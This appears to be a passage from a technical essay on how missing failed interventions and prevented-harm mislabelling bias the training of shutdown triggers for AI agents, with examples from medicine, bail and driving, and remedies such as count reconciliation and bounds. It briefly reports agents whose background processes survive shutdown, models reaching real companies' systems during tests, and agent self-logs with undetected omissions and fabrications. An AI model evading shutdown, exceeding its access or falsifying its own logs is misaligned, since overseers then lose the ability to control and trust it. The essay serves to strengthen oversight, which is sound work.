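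In this example, stopping an episode carries a penalty of 5, and harm carries a penalty of 100. Of the episodes that would otherwise end in harm, stopping at the early sign fails to prevent it in 5%, and stopping at the late sign fails in 50%. Stopping never causes harm.

| | Stop at the early sign | Stop at the late sign |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes stopped | 1,000 | 150 |
| Cost of stopping | 5,000 | 750 |
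| Harm after a failed stop | 5 episodes: 500 | 45 episodes: 4,500 |
| Harm in episodes never stopped | 0 | 10 episodes: 1,000 |
| **True cost** | **5,500** | **6,250** |
| **Apparent cost without failed interventions** | **5,000** | **1,750** |

Doing nothing would cost 10,000, so both policies are worthwhile, and stopping early is better. Suppose the firm has tried both policies, but its log is missing every failed stop. The firm will conclude that stopping always works. Its estimated cost of stopping early falls by only 500, because few early stops fail, but its estimate for stopping late falls by 4,500. The 10 harmful episodes without a late sign stay in the log because nobody intervened in them. The firm will therefore choose to stop late, expecting a cost of 1,750, but the actual cost will be 6,250.

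Late stopping costs 1,750 plus 100 for every failed stop. It therefore costs more than early stopping, whose true cost is 5,500, if it fails in at least 38 of the 90 harmful cases, or about 42%. If it failed in only 27, it would cost 4,450 and be the right choice. The filtered log would then lead to the right policy, although it would understate the cost of late stopping by 2,700.

The ranking can reverse even if the log keeps most of the failures. Suppose the log keeps all the successful stops, and the firm applies the logged failure rates to all the episodes it would stop. Late stopping then looks cheaper if the log loses more than about 26% of the failures.

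### Acting too late

Waiting can be sensible even when interventions become less effective with time. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues found that delaying an alarm until the risk score had stayed high for several events sometimes reduced costs by 20% or more, because a brief spike no longer set off the alarm. But the best delay depends on how quickly effectiveness falls, and the missing failures would have shown that.

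The closest experimental parallel comes from driving. A driving world model uses the current camera image and the car's planned path to generate video of what is likely to happen next, so a car could use one to compare braking with driving on. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that driving datasets contain very few collisions, partly because the people who record them usually act in time to prevent one.

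The researchers gave two existing models, Vista and GEM, the view from a car half a second before each of 100 real collisions. Vista generated a collision in 9 cases and GEM in 12. In most of the others, either the car left its specified path, often by slowing or stopping, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. The researchers' new model, trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, generated a collision in 86 cases.

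The researchers also tested whether this affected decisions. In six trials, a safety driver drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart. The researchers used Vista and the new model to choose between braking and driving on at five recorded moments before the dummy began to cross and five afterwards. Once the dummy was crossing, Vista chose braking at 30% of the moments and the new model at all of them. The new model made three mistakes, all of them choosing braking at the last recorded moment before the dummy moved. Neither model controlled the van, and the new one takes about 23 seconds to generate a clip.

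The missing collisions may not explain the whole difference. The new model's training also put extra weight on other road users, and its accident videos came from the same collection as the test scenes, though from different recordings.

The parallel with a trigger is also imperfect because the missing cases cause different errors, though both encourage waiting. Driving logs lack collisions of every kind, so Vista underestimates *h*₀, the danger of carrying on. A log that lacks only failed interventions still contains the harm that occurred when nobody intervened, so a trigger trained on it instead underestimates *h*₁, the danger that remains after a late stop.

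### Situations where stopping usually fails

Filtering also removes most of the evidence from the situations where an intervention is least reliable. Suppose some agents start a background process that keeps running after a shutdown, and attempts to stop these runs fail 95% of the time. If the firm has tried to stop 200 of these runs and the log drops every failure, only the 10 successes remain. The trigger will still score the next such run, but it will base the score on those 10 successes and on other runs that look similar, most of which were easy to stop.

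*SafeExplorer* (2026) shows how much an intervention's success can depend on where it begins. In the study, a recovery controller takes over a simulated robot when the main controller leaves a safe region. The researchers logged the state at each takeover, replayed the recovery from there and counted how often the robot survived. Recovery worked about 100% and 97% of the time for the HalfCheetah and Go1 robots. For a third robot, Ant, it worked 70.4% of the time in one version of the system and 91.3% in the full version. The researchers attribute the difference to a component that steers the main controller towards states where recovery tends to succeed.

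These figures come from one representative training run per setting, so the exact gap may differ in other runs. But if someone had deleted the failed recoveries, every figure would have been 100%, and the log would have contained no evidence that Ant needed to avoid certain states.

The data used to train agents has a similar gap. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, reports that recoverable failures are underrepresented, including failed installations, version conflicts and decisions to undo earlier changes. Keeping only successful runs can remove the examples that would teach an agent to diagnose a problem and adapt. The survey covers agents, not triggers, so it is evidence that such filtering happens but not of how it affects a shutdown rule.

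### After the first action fails

If a shutdown command does not stop an agent, the firm can still revoke its credential or cut its network connection. A trigger can learn when to do this only from episodes in which the first action failed. In a log without such episodes, the first action always works, so a second never appears necessary.

Some systems rule out a second action. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues allow at most one alarm per case because they assume staff will intervene after the first. This limit is reasonable when a clerk takes over the case and can try something else, but nobody takes over when an automatic shutdown fails unnoticed.

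A fallback can change which policy is best. Suppose the cloud firm can detect a failed stop and then revoke the agent's credential. Each revocation costs 5, and revoking prevents harm in 40% of the episodes where stopping failed. After late stopping, the firm would revoke 45 credentials at a cost of 225 and prevent 18 harms worth 1,800, which lowers the total from 6,250 to 4,675. Early stopping leaves only five failures, so its total falls from 5,500 to 5,325. Late stopping therefore has the lower total once the fallback is in place. A firm with the filtered log would also have chosen late stopping, but it would have seen no reason to build the fallback that makes late stopping the better choice.

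### Test scores with the same bias

Developers normally hold out part of the log to test a trigger. If the log omits failed interventions, the test set omits them too. In the 1,000-episode example, a model that predicts late stopping never fails would make no errors on the held-out records of late stops. The test would confirm the expected cost of 1,750, and a larger test set would only make the firm more confident in that figure. The held-out runs used to test AgentForesight had passed the same selection rules as its training runs.

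A model is well calibrated if, for example, harm follows in 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% risk. Phelps and colleagues point out that a model that is well calibrated on undersampled data will not be well calibrated on new data. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Ground(less) Truth* that tools that support human decisions often predict a convenient substitute for the outcome people care about, and that a high score on held-out data shows only that they predict the substitute well. For a trigger trained on a filtered log, the substitute is harm among the interventions that stayed in the log.

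The driving study shows how an ordinary test can make the worse model look better. On 50 clips without a collision, Vista generated a false collision in 2% and the new model in 8%. The new model's video quality on routine driving was similar or better. A developer who tested only on routine driving would have had little reason to prefer the new model and might have rejected it for its false collisions.

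An assumption can carry over from training to testing in the same way. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tested their alarms on later cases from the same logs, but they used the assumed effectiveness of interventions both to choose the threshold and to calculate the cost in the test, so the test would not reveal an error in that assumption. To address this, they repeated the calculation for effectiveness values from 0 to 1 and found, as expected, that alarms saved more when interventions were more effective.

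### When the trigger fires too often

Underestimating *h*₁ delays a trigger only if there is a later opportunity to intervene. If the only options are to act now or never, the same error makes the trigger fire too often, because the estimated benefit exceeds *C*/*L* in some cases when the true benefit does not.

In the earlier example of an agent halfway through moving account balances, stopping raises the chance of harm from 10% to 30%. With the same costs as before, the expected cost is 10 for letting the agent finish and 35 for stopping it. If the log contains no failed stops, the expected cost of stopping appears to be only 5, so the trigger will stop the transfer.

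Firing when a shutdown would barely help is usually less serious. At step 7 of the database run, a shutdown causes a loss of 5 and reduces the expected loss from harm by 3. If the log keeps failures a third as often as successes, the chance of harm after a shutdown appears to be 75% instead of 90%, and the shutdown appears to reduce the expected loss by 18. The trigger will therefore fire, but the expected net loss is only 2. If it sends an escalation instead, each pointless alarm also takes up an engineer's attention.

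A trigger can make both mistakes in the same run. With no failed shutdowns in the log, the apparent benefit of stopping the database agent is 71 points at step 6 and 93 at step 7. A trigger that waits for the largest apparent benefit would skip step 6, when stopping would very likely have worked, and fire at step 7, when stopping would almost certainly fail.

These errors reverse if incident handling has left failures overrepresented in the log. The trigger may then intervene too rarely or earlier than necessary.

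### When the bias does no harm

A trigger trained only on runs without intervention avoids this bias because it estimates only *h*₀. But Liu and colleagues write that acting on baseline risk "only considers one half of the story". The developer still has to supply *h*₁, for example by assuming a value for the intervention's effectiveness or setting a deadline, as fusion researchers do.

The bias also matters little when interventions almost always work. If a shutdown fails 1% of the time in every situation, deleting the failures changes the estimated benefit by one percentage point, which rarely affects the decision.

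A trigger can lose its immunity when its developers retrain it. The log now includes runs in which the trigger intervened, and the developers may pool these with the other runs to train the new model. Guerdan and colleagues cite a finding by Coston and colleagues that models trained this way underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would benefit most from an intervention. The underestimate is worse if failed interventions are missing from the log. In the earlier example, where an old rule stopped most runs at step 6, losing the failed shutdowns would lower the pooled harm rate from about 12% to about 7%.

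## When prevented harm is recorded as a false alarm

Training on a log can bias the next trigger even if the log includes every episode. If the furniture-rental firm's trigger shuts down a run at step 6 and no customer records disappear, the outcome check labels the run harmless, even if the shutdown prevented the deletion. A trigger trained on that label will treat the administrator's login as fairly safe, as in the earlier example of a pooled log.

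The label also makes the current trigger look unreliable. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs reach step 6 and the other 800 end well. If nobody intervenes, 142 of the 200 (71%) end in harm and 58 end well. An alarm at step 6 would then be false in 58 of the 858 runs that ended well, or 6.8%. If the trigger instead stops all 200, harm follows in 10 of them (5%). That leaves 990 runs that end without harm, and the label counts the 190 of these in which the trigger fired (19%) as false alarms. If stopping never causes harm, 132 of the 190 were prevented harms and only 58 were false alarms. But a developer who allows alarms in at most one in ten runs that ended well will conclude that the trigger is too sensitive and raise the threshold, and any threshold above 0.71 delays the shutdown to step 7.

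The error is greatest where the intervention works best. If a shutdown fails and the run ends in harm, the model correctly learns that the situation was dangerous, but if the shutdown prevents the harm, the model learns to treat the same situation as safe. The model therefore gives its highest scores to situations in which harm occurs with or without intervention.

### Two errors in one log

This mislabelling differs from the loss of failed interventions, although both can delay a trigger:

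| | Failed interventions deleted | Prevented harm labelled as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in the data | Runs in which someone intervened and harm followed are missing | Runs in which an intervention prevented harm look as if they were never dangerous |
| What the trigger learns | Intervening works better than it does (*h*₁ too low) | Carrying on is safer than it is (*h*₀ too low), especially where intervening works |
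| Effect on timing | Too late if it can wait; too often if it must act now or never | Too late, or never |

The benefit of intervening is *h*₀ − *h*₁, so one might expect two errors that lower both estimates to cancel. Whether they do depends on how the developer uses the log. In the earlier example, an older rule stopped nine in ten of the runs that reached step 6. If it also stopped nine in ten of those that reached step 7, a model trained on the pooled log would arrive at roughly these estimates:

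| | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of harm without a shutdown | 71% | 93% |
| Estimate from the complete log | 12% | 90% |
| Estimate from a log without failed shutdowns | 7% | 49% |

With a threshold of 0.6, a trigger trained on the complete log skips step 6 and fires at step 7. If the log also omits the failed shutdowns, the trigger fires at neither step. The two errors therefore add up when a trigger relies on a single harm score.

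The two errors do change the estimated benefit in opposite directions if the developer uses the pooled rate as *h*₀ and the rate after shutdowns as *h*₁. In the log without failed shutdowns, the estimated *h*₁ is zero at both steps, so the estimated benefit is 7 points at step 6 (the true benefit is 66) and 49 points at step 7 (the true benefit is 3). The errors would cancel only if they were the same size in the same situation. The mislabelling has the larger effect at step 6, because most shutdowns there succeed, and the deletion has the larger effect at step 7, because most shutdowns there fail.

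### Haemoglobin and age

The clearest account of the labelling error comes from medicine. Many hospitals have an early warning system that tracks vital signs and alerts staff when a patient seems to be deteriorating. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) points out that if staff respond in time and the patient recovers, a machine-learning model trained on the hospital's records will use that patient as an example of someone who came to no harm. The paper warns that such models may learn to find patients who will deteriorate regardless of treatment, when the hospital wants to find those whom treatment could help.

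Logan Ellis and colleagues used records from King's College Hospital in London to predict death within 24 hours from one measurement at a time. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, predicted death no better than chance. Age was a much stronger predictor, and the researchers ask whether a doctor called to a patient with anaemia should review the oldest patient on the ward instead. But a low haemoglobin level can be a sign of severe bleeding, which doctors can treat, unlike age. The researchers explain that doctors act on low haemoglobin and often prevent the death, which weakens the link between the measurement and the outcome.

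They describe the comparison as intentionally simplified, and it doesn't prove their explanation. The hospital had no comparable group of patients with low haemoglobin whom doctors left untreated. Haemoglobin may also predict death within a day poorly for other reasons, such as the many patients who live with mild anaemia that poses no immediate danger. Adding transfusion records to the model would not prove the explanation either. Doctors give transfusions to patients who are already in danger, so a transfusion could be associated with death even if it usually helps.

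Logan Ellis and colleagues point out that an ideal warning system would show a negative association with death in past records, because it would identify only reversible cases and staff would save all of them. Likewise, an ideal shutdown trigger would fire in every run that a shutdown could save and in no others, so its alarms would never precede harm, and all the remaining harm would occur in runs where it did not fire.

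The proposed solution is to predict when a patient enters a "risk state" rather than how the case ends. In the database run, this would mean labelling the administrator's login as dangerous whether or not harm followed. Somebody would still have to decide which states are dangerous, and the proposal includes no test of whether it works.

### When falling accuracy is good news

The labelling error also distorts how people judge a model already in use. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. When the hospital later compares predictions with outcomes, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. The models that lead to the most successful treatment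 may therefore have the lowest measured accuracy, and staff may stop trusting them.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a fall in a model's accuracy means that the model is helping and a rise means that it is doing harm. Accuracy here is the AUC, which for a trigger is the chance that a randomly chosen run that ended in harm scores higher than a randomly chosen run that did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

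In an invented example, half of an agent's runs are high-risk and half are low-risk. Without intervention, harm occurs in 60% of the high-risk runs and 10% of the low-risk ones, and a score that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.77. The firm then starts stopping all the high-risk runs. If this reduces harm among them to 20%, the AUC falls to 0.60 because the two groups now have more similar outcomes. If stopping them instead damages the firm's data and raises harm to 80%, the AUC rises to 0.85. A developer who looked only at the AUC would keep the harmful trigger and retire the useful one.

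The proof assumes that there are only two groups of cases, that their proportions stay the same, and that every case received the same treatment before the model was deployed. In this example, that means no runs were being stopped. The conclusion reverses if the earlier policy treated every case and the new one treats only the high-risk group. If an older trigger was already stopping some runs in each group, the proof does not apply, and a fall in AUC could mean either that the new trigger works or that it has become worse at identifying dangerous runs.

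In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, it is useless for treatment decisions, because its predictions can stay correct only if acting on them has left outcomes unchanged.

### Bail decisions and shutdowns

Selective labels are outcomes that are visible only when an earlier decision went one way. The standard example is bail. A judge decides whether a defendant goes free until the trial, and a researcher wants to predict who would commit another offence if released. The researcher has every defendant's criminal history, but only the released defendants had the opportunity to reoffend. Guerdan and colleagues mention a similar problem in child welfare, where an agency learns some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases it chooses to investigate.

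A detained defendant's label is blank, so the researcher can at least count the missing labels. A run that someone shut down, however, has a recorded outcome, usually "no harm". Using that outcome to estimate *h*₀ is like recording every detained defendant as someone who would not have reoffended. If judges are at all good at recognising danger, the most dangerous defendants would then look like the safest. A correct record of a stopped run would give the outcome with the shutdown and leave the outcome without it blank.

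Guerdan and colleagues treat the second problem separately and call it intervention effects. The decision changes the outcome as well as determining which outcome anyone can observe. This matters less for bail because, as Liu and colleagues note, detention by its nature prevents reoffending, although it greatly harms civil liberties. A researcher can therefore concentrate on what happens after release. But a shutdown sometimes fails, so a developer needs to estimate *h*₁ as well.

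Escalations are more like bail decisions. An engineer reviews a paused run and either ends it or lets it continue, so the log shows what happens without an intervention only for the runs she judged safe. The better her judgement, the less often those runs cause harm, which makes paused runs in general look safer than they are. OpenAI's monitor, which lets a user resume a session after a false alarm, could produce this kind of data. If developers treated the resumed sessions as typical of all paused sessions, they would conclude that the monitor pauses far too often.

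### How each trigger shapes the next one's data

Retraining repeats the problem. Suppose the furniture-rental firm retrains its trigger each month on the previous month's data alone, and the trigger fires when the score is at least 0.6. In the first month there is no trigger, and 71% of the runs that reach step 6 end in harm. The trigger trained on that month fires at step 6, and in the second month only 5% of these runs end in harm. Retraining on the second month lowers the score at step 6 to 0.05, so the trigger no longer fires there, and harm returns to 71% in the third month. If this cycle continues, the firm is protected only every other month.

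Keeping the old data makes the swings less frequent but does not eliminate them. After two months, the average rate of harm is 38%, so the trigger does not fire. It fires again only after four more months at 71% bring the average back up to 60%.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) analyses a related loop mathematically. Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes the population they make predictions about, as when loan applicants adapt to a bank's scoring system. In each round of the paper's model, a lender publishes a scoring rule, applicants may respond to it, and the lender accepts everyone whose score reaches a fixed threshold. The lender observes repayment only for the applicants it accepted, then retrains the rule on data from the latest round.

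Earlier work shows that if the lender could see every outcome, repeated retraining would settle on a stable rule, one that best fits the data it produces. This requires a mathematically well-behaved measure of error and a population that reacts only mildly to changes in the rule. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails when the lender trains only on accepted applicants. A single round of retraining can then produce a rule as far from the one complete data would have produced as the range of possible rules allows.

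Their proof uses a small example with two types of applicant. All applicants would repay, and nine in ten belong to the first type. The scoring rule has one adjustable number, from 0 to some maximum. At 0 it treats both types alike, and higher values favour the second type more strongly. With complete data, the best value is 0. But any value above 0 makes the lender reject the whole first type, so it sees repayments only from the second type, and on that evidence the best value is the maximum. A lender that starts with even a slight preference for the second type therefore moves to the strongest preference the rule can express, and keeps rejecting the 90% of applicants who belong to the first type, all of whom would have repaid.

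Nobody in this example changes their behavior in response to the scoring rule, so selection alone causes the failure. The example is contrived, since the rule cannot represent the fact that both types always repay, and it shows that retraining can fail this badly, not that it usually does. The lender also never accepts anyone below the threshold, so there is no overlap. Many safety triggers also use strict thresholds.

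Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that puts bounds on the missing outcomes. In a simulated lending market run for 400 rounds, it came closer than the other methods tested to the results with complete data. Reusing data from earlier rounds without accounting for missing outcomes performed almost the same as retraining on the latest accepted applicants. The remedy requires an assumption about how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants, and under a strict threshold this cannot be estimated from the accepted applicants.

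If a firm removes every stopped run from the training data, it has outcomes only for the runs it allowed to continue, just as the lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes. This avoids mistaking prevented harm for safety, but the next trigger then has no training examples of situations in which the current one always stops the run.

Retraining can also reinforce a pessimistic prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers a scarce form of life support only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives one group of transplant patients a 9% chance, so they go without it and die, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. The hospital would not notice if the treatment had improved enough to save some of them. A trigger that called an engineer only for runs she was likely to save could make the same mistake. Once it stopped escalating one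 kind of run, the log would never show that new recovery tools had made those runs easier to save.

### Alarms that really were false

Some runs that a trigger stops would have ended well anyway. If we could see each run under both choices, every intervention would belong to one of four groups:

| | Harm without the intervention | No harm without it |
|---|---|---|
| **No harm with the intervention** | Prevented harm | False alarm |
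| **Harm with the intervention** | Intervention made no difference | Intervention caused the harm |

A log of interventions shows how a run ended after it was stopped, but not how it would have ended if it had continued. In the example at the start of this section, 190 stopped runs ended without harm, of which 132 were prevented harms and 58 were false alarms. The log would look the same if all 190 had been false alarms, or none. More records of the same kind would not help, because they would also lack the outcome without the stop.

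False alarms may be common. In ReInBench, the dataset of agent errors that Duan and colleagues built, agents resolved about 52% of errors without help (54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks). If a monitor had responded to every error with a correction that had no effect, agents would still have resolved about 52% of the errors, and a log of the corrections would have shown a 52% success rate for the monitor.

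A reviewer might try to tell the two groups apart by reading the steps before each intervention. Results from Duan and colleagues suggest that this would work only some of the time. They trained a predictor, ReCoF, to judge whether an agent would recover from an error, given the task and up to five steps ending at the error. Depending on the agent, it identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that stayed unresolved, and about three in ten of its warnings were wrong. A reviewer could read more than five steps, but if the intervention ended the run, she too would have nothing from after the error.

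Duan and colleagues counted a recovery only if it happened within the recorded run. An agent that ran out of steps might have recovered later, since the slowest recovery on a desktop task took 78 steps. Resolving an error did not guarantee success. Among 727 runs with errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they resolved every error, 18.0% where they resolved some and 20.6% where they resolved none. An alarm about an error that the agent soon fixed may therefore look false even though the run later failed for another reason. Whether it counts as a false alarm depends on whether the developer wants to prevent errors or failed tasks.

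Some harmless shutdowns really are false alarms, so a developer cannot repair the log by counting them all as prevented harms. At step 6, this would raise the estimate of *h*₀ from 5% to 100%, when the true value is 71%. The next trigger would probably fire more often, including in safe runs, and each additional harmless shutdown would be counted as another prevented harm.

### Alerts for kidney injury

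Alerts can also change what people do without helping anyone. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomized trials of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often miss because it causes no symptoms. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports the first, which included 6,030 adults at six hospitals in the north-eastern United States. For about half the patients, chosen at random, an alert appeared whenever a doctor or other prescriber opened their record. For the rest, the software generated the alert but did not display it. Two ethics boards had classed the study as minimal risk because they thought an alert was unlikely to affect patients' welfare.

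Staff responded to the alerts by ordering intravenous fluids more often (for 38.4% of patients in the alert group, compared with 34.8% in the usual-care group) and recording the diagnosis more often. But patients in the alert group did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of them had a worsened injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of the usual-care group.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with alerts (15.6%) died, compared with 33 of 386 patients who received usual care (8.6%). The four teaching hospitals showed no such harm. The difference may be partly due to chance. Wilson and colleagues had planned to look at each hospital separately, but they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, and they did not adjust their confidence intervals for the number of comparisons. Changes in care did not appear to explain the difference,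 and *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (Medical Xpress, 2021) quotes Wilson as saying there was no "one clear culprit".

Later studies are less alarming, though not very encouraging. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial of 2,208 patients, found that alerts changed treatment but did not improve outcomes. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients in total. It found no reduction in deaths, but the injury was less likely to worsen with alerts.

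A hospital that displayed the alert for every patient could not have detected the difference in deaths. Its records would show that 320 of the 379 patients at the non-teaching hospitals had an alert and no recorded death within 14 days, and each of those cases could be read as either a false alarm or a life saved. The researchers withheld the alert from other patients at random, so they could estimate how many of the 379 would have survived without it: about 347, at the death rate of the usual-care group.

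## Detecting the bias in existing records

A developer who suspects that failed interventions are missing can't find out from the training set alone. The earlier formula for the failure rate in a filtered log, *h*₁*s*₁ / (*h*₁*s*₁ + (1 − *h*₁)*s*₀), gives zero whenever the log keeps no failures (*s*₁ = 0), so such a log is consistent with any true failure rate *h*₁ below 100%. Even if the log keeps some failures, a logged rate of 7.7% could match many true rates. The true rate is also 7.7% if the log keeps failures and successes equally often, but it is 20% if the log keeps successes three times as often as failures, 50% if twelve times as often, and 90% if 108 times as often. Collecting more episodes in the same way would only measure the 7.7% more precisely.

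Statisticians have proved more general versions of this limit. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) considers the claim that whether a variable's value is missing has nothing to do with what the value is. If an analyst fills in the gaps on that assumption, the completed data will always pass a test of it, because the assumption produced them. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) notes that if two explanations of the gaps imply the same observed data, no test on those data can tell them apart.

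There are exceptions. Suppose each record has two yes/no entries, either of which may be missing. There are nine possible kinds of record (four complete, four with one entry missing, and one with both missing), so their frequencies contain eight free numbers. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) describes models of missing data that have only seven free parameters, so they can be tested against the data. But this works only with partial records. A deleted episode leaves no record, so evidence about it has to come from outside the dataset.

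### Reconciling the counts

The simplest outside evidence is a count of interventions. In the earlier example, the furniture-rental firm's trigger shut down 1,000 runs, and harm followed in 200. The training set contained only 910 of these runs, 50 of them labelled as failures. If a separate system counts stop commands, a developer can compare its total of 1,000 with the 910 in the training set and search for the missing 90, which are in the incident file. Restoring these 90 failures raises the apparent failure rate from 5.5% to 14%.

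The counts now match, but the true failure rate is 20%. In the other 60 failures, the harm occurred after the log closed, and the outcome check labelled the runs harmless. No episode is missing, so the developer can find these cases only by counting harms as well as interventions.

| Count | Compare with | What a gap may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Times the trigger fired | Stop commands received | The command never arrived |
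| Stop commands received | Stopped runs in the training set | A filter or an incident investigation removed the run |
| Tickets sent to engineers | Escalated runs in the training set | Nobody linked the engineer's response to the run |
| Harms in incident reports, customer complaints and the database's own log | Runs labelled "harm" | The run is missing, or its log closed too early |

The developer then has to find the reason for each gap. A gap can bias the failure rate when that reason depends on how the run ended. If a faulty disk had destroyed 90 logs at random, the failure rate in the remaining logs would still be about right.

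The two counts also need to come from different systems. Some companies protect their logs with a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before it so that later edits can be detected. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that this cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. It cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. But outside logs may be hard to obtain. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes missing or detached logs as a normal feature of realistic deployments.

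A log can also be complete enough for debugging but lack what an outside reviewer needs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool history that records that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient. It also warns that keeping everything creates privacy risks. To reconcile counts, a reviewer needs only the run identifier, time, action and outcome, so lawyers might be willing to release those four fields and keep the rest of an incident file restricted.

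A company can hold records of serious harm for some time without knowing it. The incidents Anthropic found in its own test runs are examples, although they were not failed interventions. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that the review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had accessed real organisations' systems. A configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that neither it nor its testing partner had known about the error until additional monitoring detected it. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million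 transcripts to find four models* that a wider search identified four evaluations in which models had reached the open internet.

Some warning signs are visible before anyone has reconciled the counts:

- Almost no harm follows an intervention. If late stops fail 30% of the time, a complete log of 105 late stops would practically never be free of failures. Either stops rarely fail or the failures are missing.
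- Many episodes end at the stop command, so their logs cannot show whether harm followed.
- Retention varies with severity. For example, the training set might contain 35 of the 40 minor harms in the incident register but only 3 of the 40 serious ones.
- The failure rate drops suddenly when the company changes its filtering or incident rules, although the shutdown mechanism stays the same.

Reconciliation assumes that an independent system recorded every intervention and that its entries can be matched to runs. It misses interventions that no system recorded, such as an owner running to her computer to kill an agent, as Summer Yue did. If someone has deleted a run's log, the count shows that the run existed but not how it ended.

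### Bounds on the missing outcomes

If we know how many episodes are missing, we can bound the error in the log without assuming anything about why they are missing. In the example of 1,000 episodes on cloud servers, the firm stopped 150 episodes at the late sign, and 105 of them remain in the training set, none with harm. Anywhere from none to all of the other 45 could have ended in harm, so the harm rate after a late stop is between 0 and 45/150, or 30%. For early stops, 995 of 1,000 episodes remain, so the rate is between 0 and 0.5%.

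With the same costs as before (5 for each stop and 100 for each harm), the two policies cost:

| | If every missing stop succeeded | If every missing stop failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop early | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| Stop late | 1,750 | 6,250 |

Late stopping is cheaper if at most 32 of the 45 missing stops failed, and early stopping is cheaper if at least 38 did. Between those numbers, the cheaper option depends on the five missing early stops. The choice therefore changes at a harm rate of roughly 22% to 25%, which is well inside the range of 0 to 30%, so the firm has to trace the missing cases.

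It may not need to trace all 45, because finding 38 failures or 13 successes would settle the decision. A random sample could also be enough. If 15 of the 45 are chosen at random and all 15 failed, early stopping is very probably cheaper, because that result would occur less than 3% of the time if 37 or fewer of the 45 had failed.

Sometimes the bounds are enough to make a decision. Doing nothing costs 10,000, and both policies cost less than that, whatever happened in the missing runs. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, prove a related result for algorithms that make decisions about people, building on the economist Charles Manski's bounds. In some cases they can construct an alternative algorithm that is more accurate for both of two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. They can get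 a single value instead of a range if they assume that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is missing doesn't depend on what it was, but a developer who assumed this about failed interventions would be assuming that there was no selection bias.

Worst-case bounds are valid only if the count and the labels are correct. If some of the 105 remaining stops were mislabeled failures, the harm rate could exceed 30%. The bounds are also wider for the particular situations a trigger has to evaluate. Suppose the log contains 20 successful late stops of agents that had started a background process, and nobody knows what kind of agent the 45 missing stops involved. All 45 could have involved agents of this kind, so the harm rate for these agents could be anywhere from 0 to 69% (45/65).

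### How much loss would change the decision

A firm without a count of its stops cannot calculate these bounds, but it can work out how many failures the log would have to be missing before the decision changed. This is a sensitivity analysis. Suppose the cloud firm's log has kept all the successful stops, 9 of the 45 failed late stops and 1 of the 5 failed early ones. The firm sees 9 failures in 114 late stops and 1 in 996 early stops and doesn't know how many are missing. From runs without intervention, it still knows how often each sign appears. It can then assume a value for *s*₁, invert the formula to get the true failure rates, and recalculate both costs:

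| Assumed share of failures kept (*s*₁) | Failure rate of late stops | Cost of stopping late | Cost of stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.9% | 2,930 | 5,100 |
| 50% | 14.6% | 3,950 | 5,200 |
| 27% | 24.1% | 5,360 | 5,370 |
| 20% (the true value) | 30.0% | 6,250 | 5,500 |
| 10% | 46.2% | 8,670 | 6,000 |

The firm should report that the log must have kept more than about 27% of the failures for late stopping to be cheaper. Anyone who knows how the company handles incidents can then judge whether the log kept that many. A lower share is plausible, because the furniture-rental firm's training set contained only 50 of its 200 failures (25%) with the right label.

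This calculation uses the same *s*₁ for early and late stops, but the log may lose one kind of failure more often than the other. If it has kept every failed early stop, the decision changes at about 30% instead of 27%. The difference is small here but could be large elsewhere, so it's safer to vary *s*₁ separately for early and late stops. The method also assumes that retention depends only on whether the stop failed, and it cannot show which value of *s*₁ is correct. It is useless if the log contains no failures, because every value of *s*₁ above zero gives a failure rate of zero.

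### Reviewers who decide differently

When several people make the same kind of decision, one person's decisions can reveal outcomes that another's hide. Suppose a monitor pauses risky runs and assigns each at random to one of two engineers, who either stops it or lets it continue. Each engineer reviews 100 runs:

| | Strict engineer | Lenient engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs allowed to continue | 50 | 90 |
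| Harm among those runs | 2 | 12 |
| Runs stopped | 50 | 10 |
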